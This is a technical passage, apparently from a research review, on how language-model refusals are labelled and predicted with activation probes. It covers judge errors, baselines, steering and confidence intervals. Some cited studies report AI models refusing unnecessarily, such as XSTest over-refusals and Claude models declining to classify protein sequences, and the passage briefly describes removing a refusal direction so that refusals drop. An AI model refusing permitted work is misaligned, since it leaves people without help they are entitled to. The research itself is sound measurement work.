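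Searching for phrases takes little compute but misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested this method on 200 replies from 32 models, with each reply labelled by two people. A list of 31 phrases caught only 56.4% of the refusals, although it recognised 96.2% of the compliant replies. A language model fine-tuned as a judge caught 92.6% of the refusals and recognised 87.7% of the compliant replies. It agreed with the final human labels on 90.0% of replies, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (90.5%).

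Small differences in punctuation can change the result of a phrase search. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about North Koreans and Americans. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 of its refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, and a search for the straight apostrophe missed them. The error made Llama seem to refuse those prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the true ratio was 1.76. The same error could affect one language model and not another.

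Phrase lists do even worse when models decline without using stock phrases. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled 4.2 million training examples by running a judge model over each one five times. They counted a reply as noncompliant if it failed to deliver what the user asked for, which includes saying that a passage does not contain the answer. A widely used list of refusal openings found 6.3% of the replies that all five passes had labelled noncompliant, and most of the replies it flagged were compliant.

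### Partial refusals

Some replies are hard for people to label too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) collected a model's replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. Labels from WildGuard, an open classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of the replies. The annotators disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, corrected the premise of the question, or stated a limitation and then gave partial help. WildGuard labelled these replies as refusals.

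Other replies open like a refusal and then comply. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, 36 of the 297 non-refusals gave a disclaimer about being an AI before answering. Most of the altered answers in Kazei's steering experiment also opened like a refusal and then answered.

Written rules make refusal labels more consistent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tells its judge to label a reply a refusal if it discusses a harmful request but omits the usable details, and ambiguous if it only asks for missing information. Another researcher could reasonably call the first kind of reply partial compliance. A separate category for such replies avoids forcing a choice between refusal and compliance, and a judge can apply one reliably. *Blind Refusal* (2026) sorted replies into helping, deflecting and outright refusal, and its judge agreed closely with two human reviewers (kappas of 0.89 and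 0.93).

Counting partial replies as refusals can raise a refusal rate a lot. Weidener and colleagues found an overall rate of 30.2% when they counted only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when they added partial compliance and a few replies that did not respond to the request.

The definition of refusal can also change which model seems most predictable. In Gondil's study of models that predict their own refusals, counting only full refusals, rather than both full and partial ones, changed accuracy by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models but by 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama, which went from 80.0% to 79.7%.

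Gondil attributes this to style. The Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, whereas Llama tends to either refuse or help. The predictions stayed the same, so a correct prediction of refusal became a false alarm when a partial refusal stopped counting as a refusal. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 32 points, so at least 32% of its replies must have been partial refusals. About 39% of its replies were refusals under the broad definition, so at most about 8% were full refusals. Always predicting "no refusal" would therefore have been right more than 90% of the time under the strict definition.

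Neither definition is wrong, but the models had to predict refusal with a yes or no, and GPT-5.2 evidently answered "yes" for many requests that it then only partly refused. Its 56.8% figure mostly reflects this mismatch between the definition used in its predictions and the one used in the labels. The labels were also checked only lightly. Gondil reports full agreement on clearly safe requests in a sample of 100, but no formal human evaluation of the borderline ones.

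### Judge errors that are unrelated to the probe's score

Suppose the definition of refusal is settled, but the judge sometimes mislabels responses. In the simplest case, its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score. The probe is then as likely to flag a true refusal that the judge missed as one it labelled correctly, and the same applies to non-refusals.

Let p be the judge's precision on refusals, the share of replies labelled as refusals that really are refusals. Let n be its precision on non-refusals. A share p of the labelled refusals are real, and the probe flags these at its true sensitivity. The rest are really non-refusals, and the probe flags them at its true false positive rate. The labelled non-refusals are a similar mixture:

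measured sensitivity = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

measured false positive rate = (1 − n) × sensitivity + n × false positive rate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured J = (p + n − 1) × true J

For AUROC, take one labelled refusal and one labelled non-refusal. If both labels are right, which has probability p × n, the probe ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC. If both are wrong, the order is reversed. If only one is wrong, the two replies belong to the same class, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives the same factor:

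measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + n − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove both results in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Balanced accuracy minus 0.5 is half of Youden's J, so it shrinks by the same factor.

The factor depends on the refusal rate because precision does. The table shows how a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity changes the measured scores of a probe with a true balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a true AUROC of 0.95.

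| Refusal rate | Judge's precision on refusals | Factor | Measured balanced accuracy | Measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Equally good probes on two models can score 0.86 and 0.70 because the models refuse at different rates, even if the judges labelling the replies are equally good. At a refusal rate of 5%, 1,000 prompts produce 50 refusals and 950 other replies. The judge recognises about 48 of the refusals but also labels 5% of the other replies, about 48, as refusals. Half of the replies labelled as refusals are then ordinary answers, and a good probe is marked wrong on most of those.

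For a single model and a single set of labels, label errors shrink every probe's score towards chance by the same factor, so they do not change which probe is better. Menon and colleagues give evidence that balanced accuracy and AUROC are essentially the only measures that keep their ranking under any label errors of this kind. The ranking can change when the probes are for models with different refusal rates. The judge's own balanced accuracy is not enough to tell whether it does. Collot and colleagues showed that the judge's J determines how much differences between measured refusal rates shrink, but the shrinkage of a probe's score also depends on how rare refusals are.

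When refusals are rare, nearly all of the damage comes from ordinary answers labelled as refusals. In the 5% row, a judge that missed 5% of refusals but raised no false alarms would have a factor above 0.99. Judges' errors seem to be mostly false alarms. In Howard and colleagues' check of 50 replies, the judges disagreed with the human majority on five and called all five refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the same was true of seven of the eight disagreements. Both samples are small, and the second was deliberately weighted towards replies that are hard to label.

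In the data from Glass and Miron, all five passes labelled 54,004 replies noncompliant, about 1.3% of the total. WildGuard caught 96.8% of these, and its false positive rate on the replies that every pass labelled compliant works out at about 5%, but its precision was only 19.5%. If these reference labels were correct, scoring a probe against WildGuard's labels would multiply its margin above 0.5 balanced accuracy by about 0.19, so a probe with a true balanced accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.58.

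The reference labels contain some errors. Human reviewers read 150 of the replies that every pass had labelled compliant and found four that were noncompliant. At that rate, the whole data set would contain over 100,000 such replies, so some of WildGuard's apparent false alarms are probably correct. Four cases are too few to estimate the rate well.

A researcher who knows p and n can undo the shrinkage by dividing by the factor, but when the factor is small, a small error in it changes the corrected value a lot. Rechecking by hand every reply the judge labelled as a refusal is often better. In the 5% example, this means reading about 95 of the 1,000 replies and would raise the factor above 0.99.

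Running the judge several times helps less. When Glass and Miron ran their judge five times, 52% to 60% of the replies flagged by one pass did not get the same label from all five. Keeping only the human-labelled examples on which every pass agreed raised the judge's agreement with people from 83.3% to 92.0%, but cut the set from 450 to 300. This filtering removes cases that the judge labels inconsistently but leaves the errors it makes every time. The removed cases are probably also hard for the probe, so its score on the rest would overstate its performance on all replies.

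### When the judge and the probe make the same mistakes

Label errors can also raise a probe's score when the judge and the probe respond to the same irrelevant cue. The probe's predictions then match some of the judge's mistakes, and those matches are counted as correct.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for detecting wrong answers on four models and four sets of questions, changing only how answers were labelled right or wrong. When the labels were based on word overlap with a reference answer, the length of the answer predicted errors about as well as the other methods did. When a language model judged the answers instead, length performed worst. Many overlap measures penalise long answers even when they are correct, and several detection methods also rate long answers as more likely to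 be wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a detector called Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.873 on Mistral 7B's answers to one set of questions with overlap labels, but only 0.669 with labels from a judge model. Eigenscore's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length, though some of the drop may have other causes, since overlap labels contain many kinds of error. Another detector's average AUROC on Llama rose from 0.547 to 0.617 with the judge's labels.

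Length is a similar cue, because refusals tend to be short. The noncompliant replies in Glass and Miron's data averaged 216 characters and the compliant ones 504. Kashif and colleagues flagged any reply under 50 characters as a refusal, then checked the flagged replies by hand. Without that check, such a rule would label many brief correct answers as refusals. A probe on the last prompt token has no access to the reply, but it may well be able to predict that the reply will be short.

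With 2,000 prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the same judge as before labels 95 of the 100 refusals correctly and mislabels 95 of the 1,900 other replies as refusals. The probe has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so it raises 190 false alarms on those 1,900 replies.

| The 95 replies wrongly labelled as refusals | Measured balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The probe flags none of them | 0.67 |
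| The probe flags 10%, as it does other non-refusals | 0.70 |
| The probe flags all of them | 0.95 |

The probe's true balanced accuracy is 0.90 in every row, and the judge's error rates are also the same, so a reader cannot tell from those error rates alone whether a published score is too low or too high. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the probe's scores on the replies that the judge mislabelled.

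When one model both judges answers and helps to produce the scores being evaluated, the labels and scores are more likely to share mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn about this for uncertainty scores. In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers. It did so in a separate call, which weakens the link between the labels and the probe but may not remove it. Qwen also judged Llama's answers, so its error rate could differ between the two models.

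Answer length can affect labels even when the grader is strict. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that matching an answer against a list of options ignores its length, except that the grader marks any answer it cannot match as wrong. If long answers are harder to match, they will be marked wrong more often. Length could similarly affect the labels in a refusal study that counts empty or unreadable replies as refusals.

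### Prompts that a model only sometimes refuses

A model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A probe that reads the activations at the last prompt token gives the prompt the same score each time, because those activations are computed before any of the random choices. When the model refuses in some replies and answers in others, the probe misclassifies some of them.

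Suppose model A always refuses 20% of prompts and always answers the rest. Model B always refuses 10%, always answers 70%, and refuses the other 20% half the time. Both have a refusal rate of 20%. A probe that gave every prompt's exact probability of refusal would score perfectly on A. On B, its accuracy could not exceed 90%, its balanced accuracy 0.94 or its AUROC 0.97. It would score slightly lower on B even though it predicted both models' refusals as well as possible before the reply began. If a third model refused every prompt with a probability of 20%, no probe could exceed an AUROC of 0.5.

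Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation by giving four models the same 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial or compliant. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B refused most often (92.5%) and its labels changed on 27.7% of prompts, while Gemma 3 12B refused least often (78.5%) and its labels changed on 18.4%, so the variation did not simply follow the refusal rate. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text.

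For Llama 3.1 8B, a reply's label matched the most common label for its prompt 98.7% of the time when the model always picked the most probable word, but 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. A probe that always predicted the most common label for each prompt would therefore be right about 90% of the time at that temperature. The real limit on accuracy is slightly lower, because the most common label came from only five replies, including the one being tested. The limit would be somewhat higher with two labels instead of three.

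Always picking the most probable word, as Kazei did, removes most but not all of the variation. At this setting, Llama gave identical text on all five attempts for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suggests that small rounding differences in the hardware cause the remaining variation.

Some of the variation also comes from the judge. Among prompts whose five replies were identical, Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 with Qwen and 1 of 643 with Llama. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, run at a setting that allows random variation. When Larsen kept only replies that this judge and a second one labelled the same way, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That step also removes borderline replies, so the drop doesn't measure judge error alone.

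Variable behaviour probably explains part of GPT-5.2's low score in Gondil's study. For 75 of the 300 requests, the model refused some paraphrases and answered others, compared with 32 to 38 requests for the Claude models. Gondil attributes the weaker predictions on such requests to uncertain behaviour, not a failure of self-knowledge. But a model with accurate self-knowledge could have predicted some of the variation between paraphrases, so the study does not show how much of it was random.

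### Cases lost because a model declines to take part

Refusals can also remove cases from a test set before scoring. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, asked three Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. The set had 482 toxins, chosen as safe stand-ins for dangerous agents, and 362 harmless proteins. Two of the models often declined to give a verdict, and did so far more often on the toxins. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

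| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined, of 482 toxins | 368 | 399 | 0 |
| Declined, of 362 harmless proteins | 24 | 136 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy without the declined cases | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy with declining counted as "hazardous" | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy with declining counted as "harmless" | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

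Opus scores as a fairly good toxin detector or a nearly useless one, depending on how the researcher treats the 392 sequences it declined to judge. Excluding them removes 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless proteins, so it is not a neutral choice. Counting them as "hazardous" gives the highest score and suits a system that blocks anything the model will not discuss. Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal does not show that the model recognised the toxin, because refusals reflect a policy that correlates with hazard.

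A study of refusal probes would lose cases if its judge declined to label the most harmful exchanges, or if the researcher dropped prompts that a provider's filter had blocked. The lost cases would mostly be refusals, and probably the more serious ones, so balanced accuracy and AUROC could change.

Ali and colleagues record refusals, missing responses, technical failures and scored answers separately for each class. In a smaller test, they had no response from DeepSeek for 65 of 200 sequences, and they listed these as missing instead of assuming a refusal. Kashif and colleagues likewise recommend treating refusal as a separate outcome. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. An audit that drops refusals before measuring bias would miss that difference. Including the refusals did not help, because most of the bias measures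 that could distinguish between replies scored a polite refusal as unbiased. This made the model look fairer to the group it refused more often.

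## What the probe adds to the prompt

Even if every label is correct, a balanced accuracy or AUROC well above 0.5 shows only that a probe does better than guessing. The probe may use information specific to the model, or only features of the prompt that any text classifier could use. On ConfabQA, for instance, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about recent events. A rule that predicted refusal for every recent question would have a balanced accuracy of 0.69 without any access to the model.

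### The prompt-only baseline

The usual control is a prompt-only baseline, a classifier that is trained on the same labels as the probe but is given only the text. Kazei trained four. The first counts words and pairs of words, and gives more weight to those that occur in few questions. The second uses eight simple features, such as the length of the question and the year it mentions. The third adds the question's subject to those features, and the fourth also adds whether the question is well known, obscure or recent. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the best baseline.

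The text classifier's baseline differs between models even when the questions are the same, because the labels differ. If a model declines nearly all questions about recent events, a text classifier can learn that rule, leaving little for the probe to add. The text helps less when refusals depend on which facts the model has learned.

These are the results for telling refusals from wrong answers on ConfabQA, where word counts were the best baseline for all three models. The last row is derived from the other rows.

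| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-count classifier | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Probe | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Margin, in points | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Share of the classifier's errors removed | 41% | 50% | 34% |

The probe's margin on Llama is small mainly because a question's date almost determines whether Llama refuses it. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions it failed, but only about 25 of the 57 older ones. A rule that predicted refusal for recent questions and a wrong answer for older ones would be right 93.2% of the time, nearly as often as the word-count classifier. The probe's gain of 2.2 points is about 12 questions, and Kazei notes that this gain is within the variation between the five test parts.

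For Qwen, the date explains less. When Kazei kept only the recent questions, on which Qwen sometimes refused and sometimes made up an answer, the margin rose to 9.6 points.

The size of these margins depends partly on the layer used and on whether the probe is applied before or after the model reasons. Kazei reports the best of 29 layers, which looks good partly by luck. In a check with shuffled labels, the best layer still beat the word-count classifier by 0.6 points on average, and by 1.3 points or more about one time in twenty. That is too little to explain the results for Qwen and Gemma. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, avoids this problem by choosing the layer on the training data alone. Its probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned about the case, and substantially afterwards.

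The probe's margin over the word-count classifier also depends on the choice of judge. Qwen had labelled its own replies, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled them using web searches, the margin fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. (The first figure differs slightly from the table because Kazei refitted the classifier.) Mistakes shared by Qwen's labels and activations, or errors in the new labels, could explain the drop. Either way, the margin is less certain than the probe's accuracy, which fell by only about two points.

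### Llama's refusals on other questions

Llama's refusal probe had a much larger margin on the balanced PopQA and TriviaQA samples. The margins below are averages over 30 random samples, and the ranges give the smallest and largest margins.

| | Refusals per sample | Best text classifier | Probe | Margin, in points | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, PopQA | 297 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 18.4 | 16.2 to 21.7 |
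| Llama, TriviaQA | 252 | 64.8% | 90.2% | 25.4 | 22.8 to 29.8 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 39 | 76.0% | 86.3% | 10.2 | 0.0 to 20.4 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 28 | 57.4% | 73.3% | 16.0 | −3.5 to 32.3 |

Llama's margin is at least eight times as large here as on ConfabQA. Its small margin on ConfabQA therefore came from the test set, and that result alone would have wrongly suggested that Llama's activations add almost nothing to the text. Besides the balanced classes, the questions are different and don't single out recent events, and the other replies now include correct answers as well as wrong ones. Kazei's results don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

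Qwen's margin on PopQA is smaller than Llama's because the two probes are about equally accurate, but the text alone predicts Qwen's refusals better. The difference in margins may not be real, since Qwen's range includes Llama's margin. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because all of Qwen's samples contain the same few refusals.

### Predicting correct answers

Researchers have tested prompt-only baselines more thoroughly on a related task, predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store much factual knowledge. It predicted from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six question sets. It could do this because some subjects are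 harder for Llama than others, and because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly than an open one.

On ParaRel, one of the sets, the text encoder scored 0.826 and a small neural network on Llama's activations scored 0.888. Seo and colleagues then trained and tested on different subjects, so that learning which subjects are hard no longer helped. The text encoder fell to 0.576 and the network to 0.703. The advantage from using the activations therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

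Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on it and five other datasets. Their prompt-only baseline was a logistic regression on a 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embedding of the question. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models, calculated from the published figures.

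| Test questions | Text classifier | Probe | Models on which the probe did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2 of 6 |

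The text classifier usually did better on the kind of questions it was trained on, but the probe did better on most new kinds, often by a lot. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text does not. The result supports this, but the probe's advantage on new questions could also come from how the two methods were fitted. The probe uses only the difference between two averages, while the text classifier fits thousands of separate weights and can more easily pick up patterns specific to TriviaQA. Using the difference of averages for both would separate the two explanations.

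These probes also partly detect abstention. Some of the models answered "I don't know" unprompted, which counted as a wrong answer, and those questions had the lowest probe scores. If a model abstains often, a correctness probe can therefore score well just by predicting abstentions. Kazei checked for this on Llama 3.2 3B, whose correctness probe beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points on PopQA. With refusals removed, the margin was 20.8 points, so most of it came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

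The results of Kazei's own transfer test varied widely between models. Kazei trained each probe to predict correct answers on one of the three question sets, then tested it on the other two without refitting. The margins here are over the majority-class baseline, not a text classifier.

| | Average margin on the same set | Average margin on the other sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 15.2 |
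| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | −1.2 |

Llama's probe kept 81% of its margin, but Gemma's probe, trained on ConfabQA, was right only 38.3% of the time on PopQA, where always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 80.2% of the time. Kazei takes this to mean that the probe had learned patterns specific to one set of questions. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. If the probe's scores were higher on PopQA, it would predict too many correct answers even if it ranked the questions well. AUROC would distinguish these two explanations because it measures only the ranking.

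This test covered only correctness. Gemma and Qwen refused too few PopQA and TriviaQA questions for a similar test of refusal probes. Llama refused enough questions, but Kazei has not yet run that test.

### Stronger baselines

A probe may beat a word-count classifier without using anything specific to the model. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they also contain much of the question's meaning. A probe could use them to recognise a hard question, much as someone who knows the subject but not the model would.

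Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by replacing the text classifier with a probe on a different model. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on Gemma's, using Llama's results as the labels for both. Across models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes on the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On factual questions, though, two models both succeed or both fail about 80% of the time, so information about whether one will succeed is also information about the other.

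They therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's activations did for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The advantage was small. With the larger Qwen3-32B included, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. This test also somewhat favours the model's own probe. If Gemma's activations show whether Gemma will succeed, they will give the wrong prediction for Llama on these questions, because Llama does the opposite.

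The same control would suit refusals, on which models such as Llama and Qwen disagree much more. If a probe on Qwen's activations predicted Llama's refusals as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, the Llama probe's advantage over a classifier that sees only the text would come from a better representation of the questions, not from information about Llama's decision.

Another demanding baseline uses the model's output probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a classifier based on entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). A much simpler measurement may therefore predict this sensitivity as well as the probe does. Because entropy is also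 computed from the model's outputs, the result doesn't show that the probe uses only information available in the prompt.

For refusals, the simplest such measurement is the first word of the reply. In the sample that Kazei used for steering, all 30 of Qwen's refusals began with a typical refusal word, as did 3 of 30 wrong answers. That word alone would predict refusal with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on those questions. The probe at layer 28 has a balanced accuracy of 0.874 on the full set, and the model computes its first word directly from the same activations. The first word would be less useful on Gemma, where 16 of 30 refusals and 4 of 30 wrong answers began with a refusal word, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.70. It would be useless on Llama, where all 15 refusals and all 12 wrong answers in the sample began with one.

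### Unanswerable questions and actual abstentions

A probe can also score well because its label describes the prompt rather than the model's behaviour. A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used the SelfAware questions, of which about 2,340 are answerable and about 1,030 have no definite answer because, for example, they ask for an opinion or about the future. A linear probe on the last prompt token distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but Llama abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. A second probe, which predicted whether the model abstained correctly, never exceeded 74.1%.

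The first score is weak evidence that the model represents whether a question has an answer but fails to use that information. Seo and colleagues point out that SelfAware fixes its labels in advance, so "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whatever information the model has about mountains. The answerable questions also come from existing quiz sets, while the SelfAware researchers wrote or collected the others separately. The wording alone may therefore distinguish the two groups. The experiment did not test a classifier that used only the text, so it is unclear how much of the 97.4% required access to the model.

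The second label combines a fact about the question with a fact about the reply:

| | Llama abstained | Llama answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable question | 252 | 780 |
| Answerable question | 641 | 1,696 |

Only the 252 replies in the top left are correct abstentions. The experiment's description doesn't make clear whether the negative class was the other 780 unanswerable questions or everything else. If it was everything else, it included 641 abstentions, more than twice as many as the positive class. A perfect detector of unanswerable questions would then have a balanced accuracy of 87% on this label, well above 74.1%, even though it has no information about what Llama does.

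The low score would then be weak evidence about how strongly the activations encode abstention. Only 7.5% of cases would be positive, and a logistic regression with the default threshold of 0.5 misses many positives when they are that rare. Errors by the judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, could also lower the second score but not the first. A person checked 15 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

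A label for abstention itself would separate the 893 questions on which Llama abstained from the 2,476 that it answered. Answerability does not help predict abstention. Llama abstained slightly more often on answerable questions (27.4%) than on unanswerable ones (24.4%), so predicting abstention for every unanswerable question would give a balanced accuracy of 0.48. Among the unanswerable questions, those Llama answered looked more unanswerable from its activations, on average, than those on which it abstained.

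A near-perfect probe for a property of the question can therefore be useless for predicting the model's behaviour. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the answer the model will choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the right answer was correct more often than the model itself, so it must sometimes have disagreed with the model's choice.

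In safety research, the corresponding property of the prompt is harmfulness. Probes for it can rely on superficial patterns, as *False Sense of Security* (2025) found when probes with over 98% accuracy lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. Papers disagree on how closely harmfulness and refusal match in the activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds two distinct directions, while *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that the directions largely coincide in five models, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0). Even at 0.86, the directions are about 30 degrees apart, so they can rank individual prompts differently.

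### Prediction and cause

Even a probe that beats every baseline may be detecting something that accompanies refusal without causing it. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

One test is to steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations. Kazei did this on Qwen with two probes of similar accuracy, 89.4% and 88.9%. One used the activations after the model's final rescaling step, and the other used those just before it. At the same strength, the first probe's direction made 92% of wrong answers open with a refusal word, compared with 41% for the second. Accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting which direction had more influence on the model.

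Subtracting the first probe's direction at low strength left only 12 of 30 refusals in place, while subtracting random directions of the same size left 29 or 30, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to the probe's direction. But forcing Qwen to begin its reply with "As", without editing the activations, produced refusals on 37% of the questions it had answered wrongly, about as many as the 30% from adding the direction. The direction seems to affect refusals mainly through the first word.

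Adding a direction can also cause a refusal either by making the request seem harmful or by triggering the refusal more directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The two directions had opposite effects in a second task designed to tell them apart.

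A different test removes the direction. If w is a direction of length one and x is the activation vector, the new vector is:

x − (w·x) × w

Removing the direction w from the activations leaves them unchanged except that they no longer vary along w. If the model relied on that direction to refuse, it should then refuse less often. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma 2, the difference between the average activations of the two classes detected refusals with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting this difference at increasing strength steadily reduced refusals. Removing that direction, however, raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a logistic regression direction from the same layer did reduce refusals.

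The likely reason is that a difference of averages includes anything that tends to accompany refusals, such as a prompt's length or formality. The experimenter took out the main way activations varied within each class and recalculated the difference. Removing the new direction then lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

If removing the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the information. Other directions may carry the same signal, and later layers may restore what was removed.

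## Reporting results across model families

Comparing probes across models requires a margin of error for each score. When refusals and non-refusals are very unequal in number, the margin depends mostly on the number of cases in the rarer class, so it can be wide even if the test set is large.

### The margin of error of balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy averages two proportions measured on separate prompts. Its standard error is:

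½ × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / refusals + specificity × (1 − specificity) / non-refusals]

Of the 487 recent questions that Llama 3.2 3B failed on ConfabQA, it refused 475 and answered 12 wrongly. Kazei doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity of Llama's probe, so suppose they are 0.95 and 0.75:

½ × √(0.0475 / 475 + 0.1875 / 12) = ½ × √(0.0001 + 0.0156) = 0.063

The balanced accuracy is 0.85, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from 0.73 to 0.97. More than 99% of the variance comes from the 12 wrong answers. Ten times as many wrong answers would cut the standard error from 0.063 to 0.020, but adding refusals in the same proportion would leave it almost unchanged.

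Llama's probe ran on all 544 failed questions, about 44 of which Llama had answered incorrectly. With the same error rates, the standard error would be 0.033. For the Qwen3-1.7B probe, with 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, it is 0.017.

The formula understates the uncertainty when a probe gets every case in a small class right. If the Llama probe had recognised all 12 wrong answers, the estimated variance of its specificity would be zero, and the estimate of balanced accuracy would seem precise to within one point. But a probe with a true specificity of 80% would get all 12 right about 7% of the time.

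The posterior distribution proposed by Brodersen and colleagues avoids this problem. The method initially treats all values of sensitivity and specificity as equally likely, updates each with the observed counts, and computes the distribution of their average, the balanced accuracy. For a probe that recognises 9 of the 12 wrong answers and 95% of the refusals, the 95% interval is about 0.70 to 0.93. The posterior is a better choice than the formula when either class has only a few dozen cases, or when either rate is close to 0 or 1.

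### The margin of error of AUROC

The AUROC of the Qwen probe compares each of 147 refusals with each of 402 wrong answers, which makes 59,094 pairs. Each refusal appears in 402 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.001, which is far too small.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for the overlap. With A for the AUROC, m for the number of refusals and n for the number of non-refusals:

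standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n)}

Q1 is the probability that two randomly drawn refusals both score higher than one non-refusal, and Q2 is the probability that one refusal scores higher than both of two randomly drawn non-refusals. A researcher with the scores can calculate both directly. For a reader who has only the published AUROC, A, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A). For the Qwen probe's AUROC of 0.944, these give a standard error of 0.013 and an interval of 0.92 to 0.97.

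The shortcut is unreliable when the classes are very unequal in size, because the standard error it gives depends on which class the researcher calls positive. With 475 refusals, 12 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.028 if refusals are the positive class and 0.060 if wrong answers are. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) uses a version by Newcombe that replaces both m − 1 and n − 1 with half the total number of cases, minus one. This version gives 0.047 whichever class is positive.

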